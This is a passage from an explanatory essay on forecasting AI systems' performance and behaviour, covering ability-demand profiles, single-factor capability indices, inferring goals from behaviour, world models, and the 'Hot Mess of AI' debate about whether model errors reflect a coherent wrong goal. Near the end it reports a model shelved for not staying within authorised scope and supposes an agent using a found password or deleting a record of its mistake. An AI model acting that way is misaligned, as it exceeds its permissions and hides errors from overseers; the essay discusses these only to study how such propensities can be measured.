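| Learning from examples | 4 | 3 | −1 | 27% |
| Logic | 3 | 5 | +2 | 88% |

One of the formulas that Zhou and colleagues tried takes the geometric mean of the chances:

forecast = (0.88 × 0.27 × 0.88)^(1/3) = 0.59

(The full version uses all 18 demands and the chance of guessing the answer.) The profile also explains the forecast, since a limited ability to learn from examples holds this model back. If that ability rose from 3 to 5, the forecast would rise to 83%.

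But 59% looks too high. The question's highest demand is for learning from examples, so the model's curve for that ability gives it a chance below 50%. The mean is higher because the model is strong in attention and logic. If the model had to meet all three demands, and its success on each was independent, its chance would be 0.88 × 0.27 × 0.88, or 21%. A forecaster with the profile therefore still needs a rule for combining its numbers. Zhou and colleagues found that probabilities from the geometric mean differed from actual success rates by about 21 percentage points on average. A slightly different mean reduced the difference to 11 points.

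They made their main forecasts without the profile, by training a separate random forest on each model's past results. A random forest averages many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no tests such as "is the logic demand above 3?" It learns from the data how the demands combine, then uses a question's 19 ratings to estimate the probability of success.

### How the forecasts did

Zhou and colleagues judged the forecasts in two ways. *Discrimination* is the chance that the predictor gave a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5, and so does using the model's average score as the forecast for every question. *Calibration error* is the average gap between the predicted probabilities and the actual success rates. If a model solves 60% of the questions on which the predictor gave it a 70% chance, the gap for those questions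 is 10 percentage points.

They compared their predictor with two others that work from the wording of the question. One was a small Llama model trained to predict success from the full text, and the other was a random forest that used averaged word embeddings. For the harder tests, they left entire tasks or benchmarks out of the training data. The table gives discrimination, with calibration error in brackets. The averages give more weight to more accurate models.

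| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 (1.1 points) | 0.81 (2.2) | 0.75 (3.7) |
| Trained Llama model | 0.84 (4.3) | 0.79 (7.5) | 0.69 (12.1) |
| Word codes | 0.81 (3.2) | 0.74 (4.7) | 0.48 (11.4) |

The benchmarks in the last column were not used to train the predictor, so they test it out of sample. The demand ratings predicted success as well as the trained Llama model on familiar tasks and better on unfamiliar ones, and the probabilities predicted from them stayed fairly accurate throughout.

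The forecasts worked less well for the strongest model. For OpenAI's o1, discrimination fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues think the main reason is that they had too few very hard questions. o1 answered 84% of the collection correctly, which left few failures to learn from, and today's models would presumably leave even fewer.

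Microsoft reports that the method predicts performance on unfamiliar tasks with "approximately 88% accuracy" for models like GPT-4o. That figure seems to be GPT-4o's discrimination score of 0.88, which comes from familiar tasks and isn't the share of forecasts that were right.

How much of the success comes from the 18 scales? Zhou and colleagues also tried much simpler inputs.

| Input to the random forest | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
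|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The six most useful ratings | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Only unusualness, length and guessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o's answer to "how difficult is this, from 1 to 5?" | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

On familiar tasks, the full set predicts success far better than a single difficulty rating. On new benchmarks, where a forecaster needs the most help, the advantage shrinks to 0.05. Three features that aren't abilities also predict a good deal. I think this is decent evidence that dividing difficulty into several kinds helps, but weak evidence that these 18 are the right ones.

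### One number for each model

The opposite approach gives each model a single latent ability. The research group Epoch AI does this in its Epoch Capabilities Index, using the method described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). Each model gets a capability, and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score follows the Rasch formula, with the gap between capability and difficulty multiplied by the slope.

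The researchers choose all these numbers together to fit the known scores as closely as possible. This lets them compare models that never took the same test. Suppose two benchmarks have slopes of 1 and difficulties of 2 and 4. A model that scores 27% on the harder one must have a capability of 3, so it should score about 73% on the easier one. Researchers can check this prediction by running the easier test.

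The index is compact and useful for following progress over time, but it forecasts average scores, not answers to individual questions. It also can't forecast a score on a new benchmark until some models have taken it, because nobody knows the benchmark's difficulty before then, while ADeLe's ratings are available before any model has taken it.

A single number can work because models that do well on one test usually do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman found the same pattern in people in 1904 and called the common factor *g*. In *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (2023), David Ilić reported that one factor accounted for 85% of the variation in test scores across models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto reported nearly 80% in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024).

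In *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors rather than one across 29 models, and interpreted them as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. A year later, Ilić and Gilles Gignac again found a general factor, in 591 models. Zhou and colleagues think the studies reached different conclusions mainly because they sampled different models. If so, this would be a serious problem for any theory of what the factors are, because every new generation of models changes the sample.

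A strong common factor across models also doesn't show that any one model has a general ability. For example, the factor could appear across three models even if arithmetic and translation depend on completely separate parts of each one.

| Model | Training budget | Sums correct | Translations correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $1 million | 20% | 30% |
| Medium | $10 million | 50% | 60% |
| Large | $100 million | 80% | 90% |

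A single factor, money, explains all the variation here, because developers who spent more improved both parts. If an engineer removed the arithmetic part from the large model, its translations would be just as good as before. Fischer's correlation between classifying skill and shoe size arose in the same way. To find a common cause within one model, researchers would have to change the model, for instance by training it further on arithmetic, and check whether its translations also improved.

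### One scale or many?

Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, argue that AI researchers often disagree about results because they have different ideas of what intelligence is. *Realists* think it is one universal capacity, which scientists can discover and use to rank systems. *Pluralists* think it consists of many capacities that make sense only in the setting where each developed. When bigger models improve on many tests, a realist concludes that the models are approaching general intelligence, while a pluralist concludes that developers have got better at building models that do well on those tests. Oldenburg and colleagues treat the two views as ends of a spectrum and say that most researchers never state their position.

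Pluralists give the example of desert ants, which find their way home by keeping track of how far and in which direction they have walked. This works well in a featureless desert but would work badly in a forest full of obstacles, so there seems to be no single best way to navigate. A realist can reply that ants and people solve the same problem, finding a path, by different methods, but pluralists answer that only an outside observer sees it as the same problem.

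Oldenburg and colleagues point out a problem with pluralism. If every way of coping with an environment counts as intelligence, then every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. Realism has the same difficulty as Legg and Hutter's measure, since someone has to choose how much each environment counts.

No experiment is likely to settle what intelligence is, because both sides can accept the same data. But researchers can test whether extra scales improve forecasts on new tasks, and in Zhou and colleagues' study the extra scales did. This result is compatible with realism, since a system with a single underlying capacity could still handle some demands better than others. More scales aren't always better, though, and Shmueli showed that a forecaster with little data can do better with a model that is too simple.

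Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue against the assumption that AI is progressing along a single scale from narrow to human-level to superhuman intelligence. They define general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter did, but deny that anyone can reduce it to one number without making arbitrary choices. Someone could list every type of task, weight each one and calculate that a system's intelligence is 3.56, but equally reasonable weights could give a very different number. They also object to using humans as the standard, because humans are good at language and bad at holding much in working memory, and another species or machine might have the opposite pattern.

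The argument about weights is strong for very different systems. A chess program and a seven-year-old could rank in either order, depending on the weights. The argument is weaker for today's language models. If one factor does explain about 80% of the differences in their scores, most sensible weightings will rank them in roughly the same order. So a single scale can be arbitrary as a definition of intelligence and still be useful for comparing similarly built systems.

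Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to have what they call *strange intelligence*, which combines superhuman performance with mistakes that few people would make. They conclude that a silly mistake doesn't prove that a system lacks general intelligence, and that a high score on one kind of test, such as an IQ test, doesn't prove that it is capable elsewhere. Both conclusions seem right, but a forecaster can't use them to predict which silly mistakes a system will make.

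Zhou and colleagues found examples of this strangeness in their data. People and GPT-4o both rated a question about treating back pain in a patient with advanced breast cancer at level 5, yet GPT-4o answered it correctly. It also got some questions wrong that everyone had rated as easy or moderate. The ratings may have been mistaken, GPT-4o may have guessed, or the results may have depended on something that the 18 scales don't cover. If strange mistakes are common, any set of scales that people find meaningful will miss some of them.

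### Predicting the next model

An ability profile describes a finished model. It doesn't show how the abilities arose or in what order, so two models could have the same profile after completely different training. When a developer releases a new model, testers have to measure it again. Zhou and colleagues reduced the work with a shorter set of 6,179 questions, which gave nearly the same profiles.

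They also trained a single predictor on the results of all 15 models, with the model's name as an extra input. It did about as well as the separate predictors. But the name doesn't help with a model the predictor has never seen, and they left finding a more informative description of each model to future work.

Zhou and colleagues came closest to a developmental forecast when they plotted each ability against the number of parameters in the Llama and DeepSeek families. Abilities generally rose with size, but on nearly every scale the largest model gained little over the second-largest. Someone could extend these curves to guess the profile of a still larger model, but Zhou and colleagues don't seem to have held back a large model to test this, and each curve has only four or five points. Abilities also depend on more than size, because learning to reason step by step raised some of them a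 great deal in models of modest size.

Ruan and colleagues reduced models' benchmark scores to a few general components and related these to the computation used in training. They can then forecast how a new model from a known family will score, but only on benchmarks used to test earlier models. Downstream scaling laws have the same limit. Ho and colleagues extrapolated the overall trend in capabilities, but their single scale can't show which abilities will improve. To predict whether next year's model will solve an unfamiliar card-sorting puzzle, a forecaster would have to predict the model's ability profile from plans for its training, then combine that profile with the puzzle's demands. Nobody seems to have tested those two steps together.

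Even an accurate profile of a future model would cover only what the model can do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses ADeLe's ratings to study propensities, meaning what a model tends to do when it could do otherwise.

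## From intelligence and goals to behaviour

A good measure of chess ability can predict who will win a game without predicting any of the moves. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) asked what people expect to see when they call Garry Kasparov a highly intelligent player, if they can't guess his moves. He imagined a weak player watching Kasparov play a lesser grandmaster. The watcher can only guess that each man will make the best move the watcher can find, so in any given position the guess is the same for both. But the watcher still expects Kasparov to win, and a loss would be evidence against the belief that he is the better player.

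Chess ratings turn the expectation into a number. Under the Elo system, which most chess federations use,

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−rating gap / 400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score 0.76 per game. This is the Rasch formula on a different scale. The ratings come from earlier games, and the next hundred games can show that the forecast was wrong.

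Forecasting the moves is much harder, because anyone who could predict all of Kasparov's moves could play as well as he does by making them. Yudkowsky's companion essay, *Expected Creative Surprises*, is about how actions can be unpredictable while their outcome is predictable. Unpredictability alone isn't a sign of intelligence. Suppose the watcher assigns probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% to three possible moves, and such estimates are well calibrated. A machine that chose moves at random with those probabilities would be just as hard to predict as Kasparov, but it would lose.

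In a later forum discussion, *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, one reader objected that coin tosses are also predictable overall but not individually, since about half of many tosses will be heads. Unlike an agent pursuing a goal, however, coins don't correct for a disturbance. If the first ten of 100 tosses are all heads, the other 90 are still expected to split evenly, so the expected total rises to 55 heads. A friend driving you to the airport, another of Yudkowsky's examples, will take a different street if one is closed and still get you there.

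### The goal is an extra premise

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting the *intentional stance*. The observer makes sense of a person, animal or machine by "treating it as if it were a rational agent" with beliefs and desires, then works out what such an agent would do. The *physical stance* instead predicts from the laws of physics and what the thing is made of.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone's path is a parabola, while a desire to reach the ground would not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "it starts heating when the room is too cold" and "it wants the room to be warm" are about equally simple. For a Go program, the intentional stance is far easier, because "it wants to win" is short and a mechanical description of the program's neural network would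 be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

Both Yudkowsky's forecast and the intentional stance require knowing the agent's goal. If Kasparov plays his young niece and wants her to win, his skill makes his defeat more certain, which is consistent with his being highly intelligent. It is safe to assume that he wants to win a championship match, but less safe to assume that a seven-year-old wants to sort cards.

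### Is it pursuing a goal or following a rule?

Orseau and colleagues turned the choice between stances into a calculation. They call a system an *agent* when an observer describes it by a goal, and a *device* when the observer describes directly how it responds to its inputs. The observer works out how probable the system's behaviour would be under each kind of description. If both kinds seemed equally likely at first,

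P(agent) = P(behaviour if agent) / [P(behaviour if agent) + P(behaviour if device)]

Suppose a toy car makes ten left or right turns in a maze that contains a charger. We could say that the car has the goal of reaching the charger and takes the best turn 90% of the time, or that it turns left 90% of the time, wherever the charger is.

| What the car does | Probability if it wants the charger | Probability if it just turns left | P(agent) |
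|---|---|---|---|
| Ten best turns, five of them left | 0.35 | 0.000006 | 99.998% |
| Ten left turns, five of them best | 0.000006 | 0.35 | 0.002% |
| Ten left turns, all of them best | 0.35 | 0.35 | 50% |

(The 0.35 is 0.9¹⁰, and the 0.000006 is 0.9⁵ × 0.1⁵.) In the last row, the two descriptions predict every turn equally well. The observer could tell them apart by moving the charger, because only a car whose goal is to reach it would change its route.

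The full method averages over many possible goals and rules. Orseau and colleagues tried it on a triangle that they moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the four balloons. Each possible rule chose the next step based on the triangle's last move and what was in front of it, which allows more than 100 trillion different rules. When the triangle ran in circles, the method favoured the device description. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the method favoured the agent description by about 940 to 1. It also favoured the agent description when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although the shortest route took 36.

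In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned back to the green one. When the method allowed only one goal per trip, it favoured describing the triangle as a device rather than an agent by about a trillion to one, but allowing the goal to change occasionally made the agent description much more likely than the device description. The result therefore depends on which goals and habits the observer considers possible. Even with the better method, the observer couldn't be sure that the triangle was heading for the green balloon until it had passed the entrance to the middle corridor.

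### The same behaviour fits opposite goals

Orseau and colleagues considered only a few goals and a simple way of pursuing them. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer could infer without such limits. They split a person's behaviour into a *reward function*, which describes what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. They proved that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

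For example, suppose a chess player has three possible moves, which would give a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of winning. A fully rational player who wants to win chooses the first. A fully anti-rational player who wants to lose always chooses the move that serves this goal worst, so that player also chooses the first. The two will play identically in every position.

Stranger splits are also possible. The player might want nothing and make these moves out of habit. Or they might want only to make the move they make at each moment, in which case they are perfectly rational.

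Choosing the simplest split, as Occam's razor recommends, does not rule these out. Armstrong and Mindermann show why, using Kolmogorov complexity to measure simplicity. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces all of a person's behaviour takes a million bits. An account in which the person wants nothing and behaves this way anyway needs only slightly more. A realistic account has to reproduce the same behaviour and also identify which choices were mistakes and how bad they were. In one experiment, for instance, an irrelevant number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic account would need to give the size of that bias in each case.

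The opposite goal isn't noticeably more complex than the right one either. A program can turn the rational player into the anti-rational one by reversing the goal and the planner, which takes only a few extra bits.

These results assume a reasonable reference machine, since a contrived one could give the right answer the shortest code. The claim that a realistic account must be longer also hasn't been proved. The argument for it rests partly on the fact that people disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their own minds. Someone who picks one realistic account is therefore adding information that the behaviour doesn't contain.

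All the splits predict the same actions, so the choice between them does not matter to a forecaster who already knows what a person would do in every situation. It matters when something changes the planner but not the goal. If a coach taught both chess players to act in their own interests, one would keep winning and the other would start to lose. The choice also matters to anyone who wants to help the person. Whatever the helper does, there is some goal, consistent with everything the person has ever done, for which the result falls short of the best possible by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

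### Assumptions that narrow the choice

People guess one another's goals all the time, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share what they call *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. We can't get these assumptions from observation alone.

One common assumption, *noisy rationality*, is that people choose better options more often, with probability proportional to e raised to the option's value. If tea is worth 2 to someone and coffee is worth 1, they will choose tea e²/(e² + e¹) = 73% of the time. This excludes the anti-rational chess player, but it treats mistakes as random, so a woman who means to get up early but presses the snooze button every morning would seem to want to be late. Other researchers have therefore modelled particular biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate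 rewards, and estimated them along with the person's preferences. Another proposal starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit the behaviour of someone who makes systematic mistakes.

Armstrong and Mindermann also suggest looking at how the person reaches a decision. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. Only one pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand and sends the money to the winner. She may want the money and be judging her chances from the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be judging her chances from his confidence.

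If Alice were a program, we could inspect it to see how she decides whether to call. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above 50%. The other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was *below* 50%. Telling them apart requires knowing what each part of the program stands for, which is easy when a programmer has labelled the variables and very hard in a brain. A neural network's parameters are easier to read than a brain, but they are also unlabelled.

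### What a capable agent must know about its world

A planner uses a goal and a model of the world to choose actions. An observer can infer an agent's goal from its actions, usually with the help of a model of the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) covered the remaining case in *General agents contain world models*, showing how to recover a model of the world from an agent's actions and goals.

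According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), people use the term "world model" for video generators and learned simulators, among other things. In the theorem, it means an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state of the world to another.

The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and probabilities that never change. The agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes permanent traps like the one in the dogmatic prior. The agent must also follow instructions with up to n steps, including ones that let it choose between two tasks. On every instruction, its success rate must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible rate.

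A robot pushing a sticky door can illustrate how the proof works. The door opens on some unknown share of pushes. We tell the robot either to press a red button and then have the door open at most 60 times in 100 pushes, or to press a blue button and then have it open more than 60 times. A competent robot will press the button for the more likely result. We then repeat the test with different numbers in place of 60. If the robot switches from blue to red at about 70, we can infer from its choices, without seeing inside it, that the door opens on about 70% of pushes.

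If P is the true probability, the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an event with an even chance of happening and an agent that does 90% as well as possible, the error in the estimated probability is at most 0.24 with 11-step instructions and 0.07 with 101-step instructions. Even if the agent does only 10% as well as possible, the error with 101-step instructions is at most 0.22. But the limit is loose for rare events. For an event that happens once in a thousand tries, the error for the better agent at 101 steps could be almost five times the probability, so a very capable agent may have a poor estimate of how likely a rare disaster is.

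The theorem does not apply to an agent whose goal depends only on the immediate result of its next action. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can be perfect without its choices revealing anything about these probabilities.

They also tested a simpler version of the method on agents trained in an artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to worlds that agents can't fully see. For agents that act partly at random, the estimates are less accurate, and the theorem applies only if the agent does more than half as well as possible.

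If an AI reliably completes long and varied tasks in a warehouse, we can infer that it has learned a good deal about how that warehouse works. The theorem also supports the prediction that an agent won't reliably complete long tasks in a setting too unpredictable for anyone to model. But Richens and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't show whether the agent uses its knowledge to plan. We also can't use it to predict what an agent will do when nobody gives it a goal, because the method supplies the goals.

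### What a system can do and what it tends to do

Kasparov has the same chess ability in a championship match as in a game against his niece, but a different *propensity* to play the best move. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, a failing that ability scores don't measure.

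To forecast a propensity, a tester needs cases where the system could have acted otherwise. Suppose an AI agent could finish a job faster by using a password it has found, and in 50 tests it asks permission first 45 times. A simple forecast is that it will ask in 90% of similar cases. Tests in which it never found the password shouldn't count, because it had no opportunity to use it. A harder out-of-sample test would use a different temptation, such as a chance to delete the record of a mistake. The ADeLe-based work on propensities mentioned earlier is one attempt to measure such tendencies on a scale, as ability profiles do for skills.

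### Are an AI's mistakes consistent?

An AI that pursues the wrong goal should make mistakes that point in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether language models fail like this or like a "hot mess", with mistakes that serve no particular goal. They gave each model the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

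Shmueli used the terms "bias" and "variance" for models fitted to different samples of data. Here, they describe repeated answers from one finished model. Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose a model estimates the length of a 10 cm stick four times.

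| Answers (cm) | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 12, 12, 12 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 10, 14, 10, 14 | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| 8, 12, 8, 12 | 0 | 4 | 100% |

The study tested models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The models included Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, all from 2025. On questions where models reasoned for longer, a larger share of their error came from variance. Those questions also tend to be harder, so the researchers compared different attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent.

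How a model fails a long task once is therefore a poor guide to how it will fail next time. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. But an agent can't average actions it has already taken, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that these experiments don't establish the paper's conclusion. Comparing attempts at the same question controls for differences in difficulty between questions, but a model might reason for longer because it has gone wrong, which would make length a symptom of inconsistency rather than its cause. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding about length but argues that the measure combines several kinds of failure, which have different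 causes and need different fixes.

The results for model size were mixed. In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were more consistent than smaller models' errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, they were equally or less consistent, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so their remaining errors became less consistent.

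Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM replied in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that in most of the experiments, larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. He also objected to the measure of incoherence, because a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost totally incoherent even though it hardly ever goes wrong. A rock would count as perfectly coherent. A very capable AI could therefore score as highly incoherent and still pursue a harmful goal effectively.

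A reply from the paper's side accepted some of this criticism, suggesting "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name and agreeing that some of the writing had overstated what the results mean for AI safety. The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* on the conference website uses "incoherence", while a later version uses "error-incoherence".

RobertM's most important objection is that the measure doesn't separate ability from propensity. A consistent mistake gets the same score whether it comes from a wrong goal or a missing skill. The smaller networks in the surface experiment had a large bias because they couldn't follow the correct path, not because they tended towards some other destination. To tell these causes apart, a tester would have to find out whether the model can avoid the mistake when doing so serves the goal it seems to have.
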